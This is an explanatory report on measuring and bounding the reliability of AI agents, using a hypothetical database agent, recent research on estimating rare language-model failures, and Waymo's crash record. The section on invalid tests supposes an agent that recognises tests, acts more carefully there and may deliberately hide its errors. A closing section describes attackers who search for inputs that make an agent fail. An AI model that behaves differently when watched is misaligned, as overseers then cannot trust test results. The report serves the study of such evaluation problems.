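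A small doubt can also account for most of the expected error rate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an agent errs less than once in 100,000 actions, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it errs once in 100. That 1% chance adds one in 10,000 to the expected error rate, which is ten times the limit the expert is 99% sure of. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of dependability claims, because nobody can remove all the uncertainty.

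Simulation lets testers run far more trials than real use does and create dangerous situations safely. A copied database simulates the real one very well, but the test may leave out other people changing the same records, or requests nobody thought to include. If testers create a million simulated jobs by changing the names in 50 templates, the results provide about as much evidence as 50 trials would, or at least closer to that than to a million.

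Frequent minor events can provide evidence about rare severe ones. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, people reported about 70 injuries for every death, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches the human injury rate. The database company could count the oversized deletions that a program blocks. If the program blocks 30 of every 100,000 actions, and audits suggest that 1 in 50 of the blocked actions would have caused an unrecoverable loss, the agent would cause about six such losses per million actions if nothing blocked them.

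This estimate depends on the ratio of minor to severe events. A self-driving car might avoid the low-speed collisions that human drivers have but make rare mistakes at high speed, and then its low injury rate would lead to an underestimate of its death rate. The ratio can also change if developers train a system specifically to avoid minor events.

Formal proof can establish that a small program meets its specification in every case, including untested ones. Nobody can specify everything a language model should do, but the company could prove that a guard program never lets the agent delete more than 20 records at once. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs may contain errors, and that they apply to a description of the system, which may not match the system itself. For example, a proof that the 48-hour delay worked on Railway's website would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent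 used the programming interface.

Such a guard can still strengthen the overall claim. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes systems whose design leads to a simple formula for their reliability. When a complex part works alongside a part simple enough that it may be perfect,

**chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complex part fails × chance that the simple part is imperfect**

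If the agent makes one oversized deletion in 10,000 actions and the company is 95% sure that the guard has no flaw, the chance that such a deletion gets through is at most 1 in 200,000 per action. The company can multiply the agent's error rate by the 5% chance of a flaw because a flawless guard never fails, so it can't fail on the same actions as the agent. But this bound averages over the company's uncertainty about the guard. If the guard does have a flaw, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. The guard also wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong 12 customers.

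A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a written argument. The company would state its claim, the conditions under which it holds, the evidence for each part and the assumptions that connect them. Pan and colleagues propose that it also list the changes that require new evidence. Writing the argument down lets an outsider find its weakest assumption but doesn't strengthen the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly, and expected that a more rigorous method would support only slightly stronger claims.

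They also described a more cautious approach in Britain's nuclear industry. Under its guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism.

### What makes test results invalid

A test with no failures is evidence only about the version tested. A developer may release a new model that is better on average but makes a mistake the old one never made. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how serious that fault could be. Live work may also accumulate too slowly to test one version before the next arrives. The agent takes about eight weeks to finish 1,500 jobs, so if its model changed every six weeks, the company would never complete a test on live work alone. The company needs a large set of jobs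 that it can rerun quickly on a copy of the database after each change.

The conditions of use can change while the agent stays the same. The company might buy a competitor whose customer records use different formats, or let sales staff send requests that only administrators used to send. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another.

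Test cases can also be easier than real ones. Suppose 5% of the agent's real actions come from ambiguous requests, and it gets 1 in 500 of those wrong. That adds one error per 10,000 actions. If the company left ambiguous requests out of its test because the right answer was hard to determine, the agent could pass without a single error even though its mistakes on ambiguous requests alone reach the limit for all its actions.

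A system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in real work. A database agent, for example, might recognise a test from customers' invented names or the absence of other users. It might have learned to take more care in settings that look like tests, without any intent to deceive. A longer test would not solve this problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the error rate under test conditions. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by using real requests and realistic data, and can audit a random sample of live jobs to see whether errors are more common there. Both measures might fail if the agent deliberately hid its errors.

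### Estimating rare failures of language models

Researchers have recently looked for ways to estimate how often a language model's rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur in ordinary sampling. Most of this work concerns harmful answers, but the statistical problem is the same for other failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

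To avoid sampling so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, they counted it as one-thousandth of an answer. This method, called importance sampling, could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

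Small changes in wording changed the results greatly. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be useless for another, so the database company has another reason to test many different jobs instead of repeating a few.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst case in a large set of requests from a much smaller set. For each of 100 to 1,000 requests, they estimated the probability of a specified bad answer. They then transformed the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them, and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.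 The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones.

Even rarer failures remain difficult to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the failure often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the overestimate.

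*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) proposed adapting methods from statistical physics. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, which pauses partly written answers, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Compared with ordinary sampling, the best version was only about twice as efficient for a failure with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, and some versions were less efficient.

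The database company can't yet rely on these methods to replace its test. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it), which buyers of commercial models usually lack. They tested single answers from models that don't reason first, but the agent takes 20 risky actions in a job. They also used another model to judge harm, and warn that this judge can make mistakes or miss failures that a capable model conceals.

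### Questions to ask about a reliability claim

Anyone who reads that an agent is "99.99% reliable" should ask:

1. What is the unit? With 20 risky actions per job, 99.99% per job is about 20 times as strict as 99.99% per action.
2. What counts as a failure, and does the figure include errors that people or programs caught?
3. How many different cases did the test include, and how many failed? With no failures, divide 3 by the number of cases to get the upper limit on the failure rate. With one failure, divide 4.7.
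4. Did the developer fix the length of the test in advance, and how many earlier tests did the system fail?
5. Where did the cases come from, and which kinds of real work did they leave out?
6. Who or what checked the results, and how many known errors did that check miss?
7. Which model, instructions, tools and permissions did the developer test, and has any of them changed?
8. Could the system have recognised the test, and has anyone compared its test results with audited live work?
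9. How much of the claim comes from trials, and how much from simulation, minor events or expert opinion?
10. What result or change would make the developer withdraw the claim?

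## How long each further nine has taken in driving

If the database agent errs once in 1,000 risky actions in tests and the company can allow only one error in 10,000, the agent is one nine short. The tests don't show how long gaining that nine will take. Driving has the longest public record of people trying to add nines to an AI system, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison.

### The march of nines

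Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called progress in driving a "march of nines" and said that "every single nine is a constant amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each tenfold cut in failures after that takes as much work as the first. As a formula, the claim is

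**total work = work per nine × log₁₀(1 ÷ failure rate)**

A product that must fail less than once in 100,000 attempts needs five nines, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time is a fifth of the work. The formula also implies that a team working at a steady pace will cut its failure rate by the same factor every year.

Karpathy offered this as a rule of thumb. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, which works out to one every 20 to 30 months, but said he didn't know the exact number. He didn't say what counted as a failure, or whether he was measuring failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre.

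### From demonstrations to driverless service

In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself. Around 2014, an early Waymo car drove Karpathy through Palo Alto perfectly. He thought the technology was close to ready, but one ride was weak evidence of that.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Two competitors each stopped after a single severe crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

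During the years of testing, people often judged progress by disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver took over from the software or the software handed back control. California requires companies to report them. These counts are a poor measure of reliability because a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, companies have some discretion over which takeovers to report, and a company can lower its count by testing on easier roads. Most takeovers also don't prevent a crash, and the count doesn't show how many do. Suppose a driver takes over once every 10,000 miles. The software alone would crash once in a million miles if 1 in 100 takeovers prevents a crash, and ten times if 1 in 10 does.

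Crash rates from the testing years understate the software's own error rate, because the test cars had a person ready to take over. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a 2017 study that put the crash rate of Google's test cars 64% below that of human drivers. The paper's own figure for Waymo's driverless cars is 68%. For the crash rate to stay so low without a person ready to take over, the software's error rate must have fallen a great deal, but nobody can tell from public crash data how many nines that was.

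### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes per mile with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
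| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

An 82% reduction is about three-quarters of a nine, and a 95% reduction is about 1.3 nines. Waymo's percentages imply that the 95% figure is based on only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

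Waymo's crash counts come from reports that American regulators require of companies operating automated cars. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeway driving, counts crashes regardless of fault, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The injury-crash comparison also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two comparisons have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage.

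### How the insurers' institute compares them

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot, while people usually report only crashes that cause an injury or about $1,000 of damage. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

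Excluding duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, there were 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies. Of these, 159 were judged to be worth reporting, or possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), an improvement of half a nine.

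The result depends heavily on which incidents count. Teoh and colleagues were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes. With those alone, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars would put it 83% above the human rate, but that comparison would include scrapes for Waymo and only more serious collisions for human drivers.

Austin was the exception to the overall result, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo had only two crashes there in just over half a million miles, so one fewer would have put its rate at about half the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison shows 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The San Francisco result, where Waymo's rate was 35% lower than the human rate, is a better reason for caution because it is based on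 25 crashes.

### Criticisms of the comparisons

Both comparisons use the average human driver, so neither shows how Waymo would do against an attentive driver in a new car. In an insurance study cited by Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models driven by people and 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles. The cars' age therefore explains little of the difference, but the study didn't separate out attentive drivers.

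Injury comparisons are somewhat too favourable to Waymo because some of its cars drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with no occupants, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage. Empty cars can't explain the whole gap, because Waymo's cars deploy their airbags whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which their airbags deploy are down by as much as injury crashes.

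Waymo's cars and human drivers don't drive in exactly the same conditions either. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't include it. In confusing situations, its cars can request help from a remote employee, so the crash rate describes the cars and the remote staff together. Karpathy suspected that such staff do more than the public realises, though he said he didn't know how Waymo's system works.

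These objections cast more doubt on the size of the reduction than on its existence. Waymo and IIHS accounted for unreported crashes differently, and both found far fewer crashes per mile.

### Tesla and the missing miles

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee on board. Nobody outside the company can calculate a comparable crash rate for them, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Tesla's customers drive many more miles using its driver assistance, but those miles can't substitute for robotaxi mileage because the customers have to supervise the car and correct its mistakes.

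*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) reports that the federal file lists 1,434 crashes of automated cars from June 2025 to July 2026, and that Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. These counts alone don't show that Waymo is the most dangerous operator. The other companies may have had fewer crashes because they drove more safely or because they drove much less. Karpathy thinks Tesla's approach will be easier to expand than Waymo's, but the crash data can't show whether Tesla's approach is as safe.

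### Deaths

Reyes, a law firm's founder writing from federal and police records, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, several vehicles collided, and early reports did not blame the Waymo.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second vehicle then struck the rider.
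- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, according to the police's preliminary account.

The records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. The accounts of the last two crashes come partly from Waymo, and official findings could change them.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. A rough calculation supports this. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each driver.) At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, but they were in two.

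With two events, the upper limit on the rate is 6.3 divided by the mileage, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is just above the human rate. The evidence favours Waymo but falls slightly short of the usual 95% standard. The Dallas crash raised the mileage needed to meet that standard to about 350 million, assuming no further fatal crashes. Even then, the result would show only that Waymo's cars are in fatal crashes less often than human drivers, not that the rate is lower by a full nine.

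Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People had caused these crashes, so the test couldn't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### More crashes in Los Angeles

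A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate per mile falls. In Teoh and colleagues' data for all cities, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but their crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

Waymo's mileage has grown especially fast in Los Angeles. Its cars had driven 16.5 million miles there by June 2025, according to EVMagz. Waymo put the total at 51.8 million in March 2026, and it reached 67.1 million in June. The cars therefore drove almost as far in those last three months as in all the time up to June 2025. At Waymo's average rate for the city, 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 13 injury crashes in those three months, or one a week, compared with about 14 in the whole earlier period. A resident would reasonably notice more crashes even if the cars had not become any worse.

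The drop in Los Angeles itself is harder to estimate because Teoh and colleagues found only six reportable crashes there by the end of 2024. Waymo's injury rate in the city is 65% below the human rate, the smallest gap in the five areas. At these rates, the service would increase total injury crashes in Los Angeles only if its robotaxis drove more than about 2.9 miles for each mile of human driving they replaced.

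### Freeways

Waymo's low crash rates come from city streets, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Freeways have also caused it the most trouble with regulators in 2026.

Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. The company recalled its cars and updated their software to handle construction and emergency closures better. The cars returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

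On 5 November, three Waymos entered another active construction closure, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

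California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order stays in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

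None of the November incidents would appear in the crash rates, even if those rates covered freeways, and neither would the cars that stalled during a San Francisco blackout. The department judged the danger by what could have happened to the workers. It also had evidence that the summer's software update had not solved the problem. But the failure rate before and after the update is unknown, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly.

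### Whether each nine costs the same

Under Karpathy's rule, the failure rate should fall steadily each year. Teoh and colleagues' figures for 2023 and 2024 show that reportable crashes per mile fell by about a third, or a sixth of a nine. At that pace, a full nine would take about six years. The rate of injury crashes fell by 70%, a pace at which a nine would take about two years, close to Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. But there were only six injury crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024, too few to establish a trend.

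Waymo's comparisons with human drivers cover a longer period. The earliest figure for injuries comes from Techyes (2023), which gives three injury crashes in just over 7 million miles. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* has the results at 22 million miles, EVMagz those at 96 million, and Waymo (2026) those for March 2026. Each row covers all driverless miles up to that point:

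| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 85% | – | – |
| 22 million | 73% | 84% | – |
| 96 million (June 2025) | – | 79% | 91% |
| 221 million (March 2026) | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million (June 2026) | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Waymo changed its methods and added cities over this period, so small differences mean little. But gaining a full nine relative to human drivers would have turned a reduction of 82% into one of about 98%, and the reductions in injuries and airbag deployments did not improve by nearly that much. Waymo did keep its advantage while driving almost 40 times as many miles in more places, which is a considerable achievement.

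One reason may be that the remaining crashes depend increasingly on what other people do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* looked at an earlier group of 45 serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off.

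Almost half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the Waymo was usually the car in front. If Waymo prevented every injury crash except these, its injury crash rate would be about 91% below the human rate, which is barely one nine. Better software might avoid some of these collisions, for instance by braking less suddenly, but it can't make the driver behind pay attention. The software could therefore make a tenth as many mistakes without the crash rate falling nearly as much.

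The crash record therefore can't confirm that each nine takes equal work, and no company publishes how much work each improvement took. Other evidence suggests that later nines may take more. If the diminishing returns from debugging in Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system had continued, a full nine would have required about 60 times as much total testing. Regardless of the engineering work involved, proving a nine also takes ten times as many failure-free miles as proving the one before.

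Karpathy's rule is still useful as a warning against judging a system by its demonstrations. A public driverless service opened in one city six years after his perfect ride, and six years after that, Waymo's cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes. When a system enters new conditions, its developers may have to regain some of the earlier nines.

Patel suggested that language models might progress faster than self-driving cars did, because they start with a general understanding that self-driving developers had to build. Karpathy doubted that the models start with as much as this implies, but agreed that software is far easier to change and deploy than anything physical. The database company can also test thousands of jobs overnight on a copy of its data, which no car maker can do on real roads. To estimate how long the next nine will take, the company would do better to record the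 error rate of each version of its agent on the same jobs than to borrow a figure from driving.

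## Where multiplying error rate by consequence misleads

If the database agent gains the additional nine of reliability it needs and meets the target of two unrecovered losses a year, at $20,000 per loss, the harm formula gives an average yearly harm of $40,000. That is less than the $83,000 the company would save by ending approvals, but comparing the two figures can mislead. Two agents with the same average harm can expose the company to very different dangers, and the average may be wrong if the quantities used to calculate it depend on each other.

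### One ruinous loss and many small ones

A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing every customer record and every backup, at a cost of $40 million, also averages $40,000 a year. The company can pay for two ordinary losses out of its budget, but if $40 million is more than the company is worth, the larger loss would end it, and there would be no later years to balance the bad one. The chance of this happening within 20 years is about 2%. Multiplying also gives one accident that kills 10,000 people the same weight as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

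The curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to the average would show the difference. To draw one, the company lists its possible losses from smallest to largest, estimates how often each will happen, and adds up the frequencies from the bottom of the list. Here is an invented list with the same two losses a year and the same average of $20,000:

| Size of loss | Times a year | Losses this large or larger, per year | Average yearly cost |
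|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.8 | 2.0 | $9,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.18 | 0.2 | $9,000 |
| $1.1 million | 0.02 | 0.02 | $22,000 |

The third column is the frequency-severity curve. It shows that the company should expect a loss of more than a million dollars about once in 50 years, so managers can ask whether the company would survive one.

### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

For accidents that kill people, engineers plot the probability of N or more deaths in a year, and some regulators draw a limit on the same graph. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the general form of the limit:

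**yearly probability of N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ N^α**

An accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times rarer if α is 1 and a hundred times rarer if α is 2, so setting α at 2 gives large accidents extra weight. The Dutch criterion for hazardous plants sets C at 1 in 1,000 and α at 2, which allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing ten or more people and 1 in 10 million of killing 100 or more. Authorities may depart from it if they give reasons.

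Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, pointed out that limit lines of this kind can give inconsistent results. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example in which one system kills ten people once in ten years and another kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each just meets a limit of 1 ÷ N. If a regulator judges them together, the limit doubles to 2 ÷ N, but the combined curve never rises above 55% of it, so two barely tolerable systems become comfortably tolerable without any change to either. Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise average harm, which is two deaths a year however the regulator groups the systems.

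People asked to choose between such risks don't consistently give large accidents extra weight either. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed surveys and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. In many of the surveys, people preferred a gamble that might kill many to the certain loss of fewer. The choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. In one famous study, the preference reversed when the question described lives saved instead of lives lost.

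The case for extra weight is much stronger at the extreme. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares the certain death of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

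*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Management Science) rejects any formula based only on the number of deaths, partly because an accident also signals future trouble. The robotaxi programmes at Uber and Cruise each stopped after a single severe crash, an outcome that a count of injuries would not have predicted.

Much of this dispute is about harm that the count of deaths or dollars leaves out. If a large loss would also bankrupt the company and cut off all its customers, the company can include those effects in the consequence, which is easier to justify than picking an exponent. But the company still couldn't survive a ruinous loss, even if it estimated the loss more accurately.

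### Losses too rare to show up in the average

The company in the table has about a 90% chance of going five years without a $1.1 million loss. Its records would then show an average loss of about $18,000 a year, less than half the true average of $40,000. If one such loss occurred in that time, the recorded average would be about $240,000, six times the true average. The company is very unlikely to record a five-year average close to the true one.

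Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when their frequency falls so slowly with size that a few large ones make up much of the total. Suppose that losses ten times larger are always ten times rarer, as in the first two rows of the table. Each row then adds $9,000 to the average annual loss. Adding rows for losses of $500,000, $5 million and $50 million would raise the average from $18,000 to $45,000, and nothing in the pattern sets a largest possible loss. Rheinberger and Treich note that the economist Martin Weitzman argued on similar grounds that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess some climate risks.

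A record in which a single loss accounts for most of the total is a warning sign that multiplying error rate by consequence may mislead. The absence of such a loss is weak evidence that large losses are rare, because by the rule of three, five years with no million-dollar loss is compatible with a rate as high as 0.6 a year.

More years of the company's own data would help only slowly, so it needs other evidence about large losses. It can look at losses elsewhere and add one like PocketOS's to its list if its agent has similar permissions. Kaplan and Garrick also suggest an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of. The company has to give this category a probability too, using whatever evidence it has, including that none of those scenarios has happened yet.

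### Errors that fall where the stakes are high

Hard cases are often also the important ones. A customer with 15 years of orders and three merged subsidiaries is more likely to confuse the agent than a customer with one address, and losing that record costs more. Suppose the company's risky actions fall into two groups:

| Type of action | Actions a year | Unrecovered losses a year | Cost per loss |
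|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 190,000 | 1 | $2,000 |
| Complex accounts | 10,000 | 1 | $38,000 |

The true yearly harm is $40,000. But suppose a manager estimates the consequence by drawing actions at random and asking what a mistake in each would cost. The average answer is $3,800, because 95% of the actions are routine. Multiplied by two losses, that gives $7,600, less than a fifth of the true harm. The general rule is

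**average of (error rate × cost) = average error rate × average cost + covariance**

where the covariance is positive if errors are more common in costly actions. The harm formula stays exact if the company averages the cost over actual losses, as its definition of consequence requires. Companies with few losses to look at will be tempted to average over actions instead.

Even a correct average becomes wrong when the mix of work changes. If 10,000 more actions on complex accounts replaced 10,000 routine ones, yearly harm would nearly double to about $78,000, even though the total exposure and the agent stayed the same. The company can avoid both problems by measuring the error rate and the cost separately for each group and adding up the results.

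Errors can also be less likely where their consequences are worse. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested programs that infer what teammates want so that a coordinator can assign them tasks. Trained classifiers made many mistakes, but rarely ones with serious consequences. In 33 of 35 combinations of program and penalty, a rule based on accuracy alone rejected a program that would have helped.

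### Copies that fail together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

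During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA's summary of the city's hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at a substation. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

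The harm formula gives the right number of stoppages whether they happen together or are spread over a year, but it assumes that each one does the same harm and is equally likely to be resolved in time. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once in ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. Four people could handle that. If a blackout makes every car ask three times an hour, the company needs 100 people, even though the cars may be driving no worse than before. A staff of ten would leave nine in ten requests unanswered.

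Waymo told the city that it can now send instructions to the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars needn't ask about each dark traffic light. This addresses one cause that can stop many cars at once, but on 4 July 2026 Waymo cars blocked San Francisco traffic again, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis also stopped on the roads of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

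Sharing a model can do harm even without a sudden shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that when many organisations screen applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each organisation's own method. If ten employers each independently reject 10% of good applicants, almost every good applicant gets an offer from at least one of them. If all ten switch to one algorithm that rejects only 5% of good applicants, those 5% get no offers. The size of the effect depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit on the loss in its hiring model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk there.

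Better models reduce joint failures less than their accuracy suggests. In Beaumaster and Schrater's tests, GPT-5.4-mini misjudged 32% of teammates and Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 11%, but the chance that three copies all misjudged the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. A statistical model fitted to the overlap in errors between pairs predicted about half as many.

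Shared errors can make harm more or less likely. Suppose two copies of an AI system are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, it occurs 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. If harm occurs when either is wrong, fully shared errors reduce it from 36% to 20%. Beaumaster and Schrater conclude that the effect of shared errors depends on whether the copies back each other up.

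A company can spot shared failures by looking for errors that cluster in time. To include them in its estimate, it has to list the events that could affect every copy at once, such as an outage or a faulty update, and estimate the total damage from each. Updating one copy a few days before the others makes the damage from some of these events much smaller.

### Attackers who look for the failing input

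The company has so far counted only accidental mistakes. It measured its error rate on randomly chosen jobs, but an attacker would look for jobs that the system is likely to get wrong.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 customer messages would lead the agent to delete the wrong table. Ordinary customers, whose messages prompt 10,000 jobs a year, would send such a message about once a decade. An attacker needs to find only one, and by trying 1,000 messages a day on a similar agent would expect to do so in about 100 days. The attacker could then send it when the damage would be greatest, and the chance that it causes the failure may be close to 100%. Angell and colleagues' tests showed that a small change in wording can turn a very rare failure into a common one.

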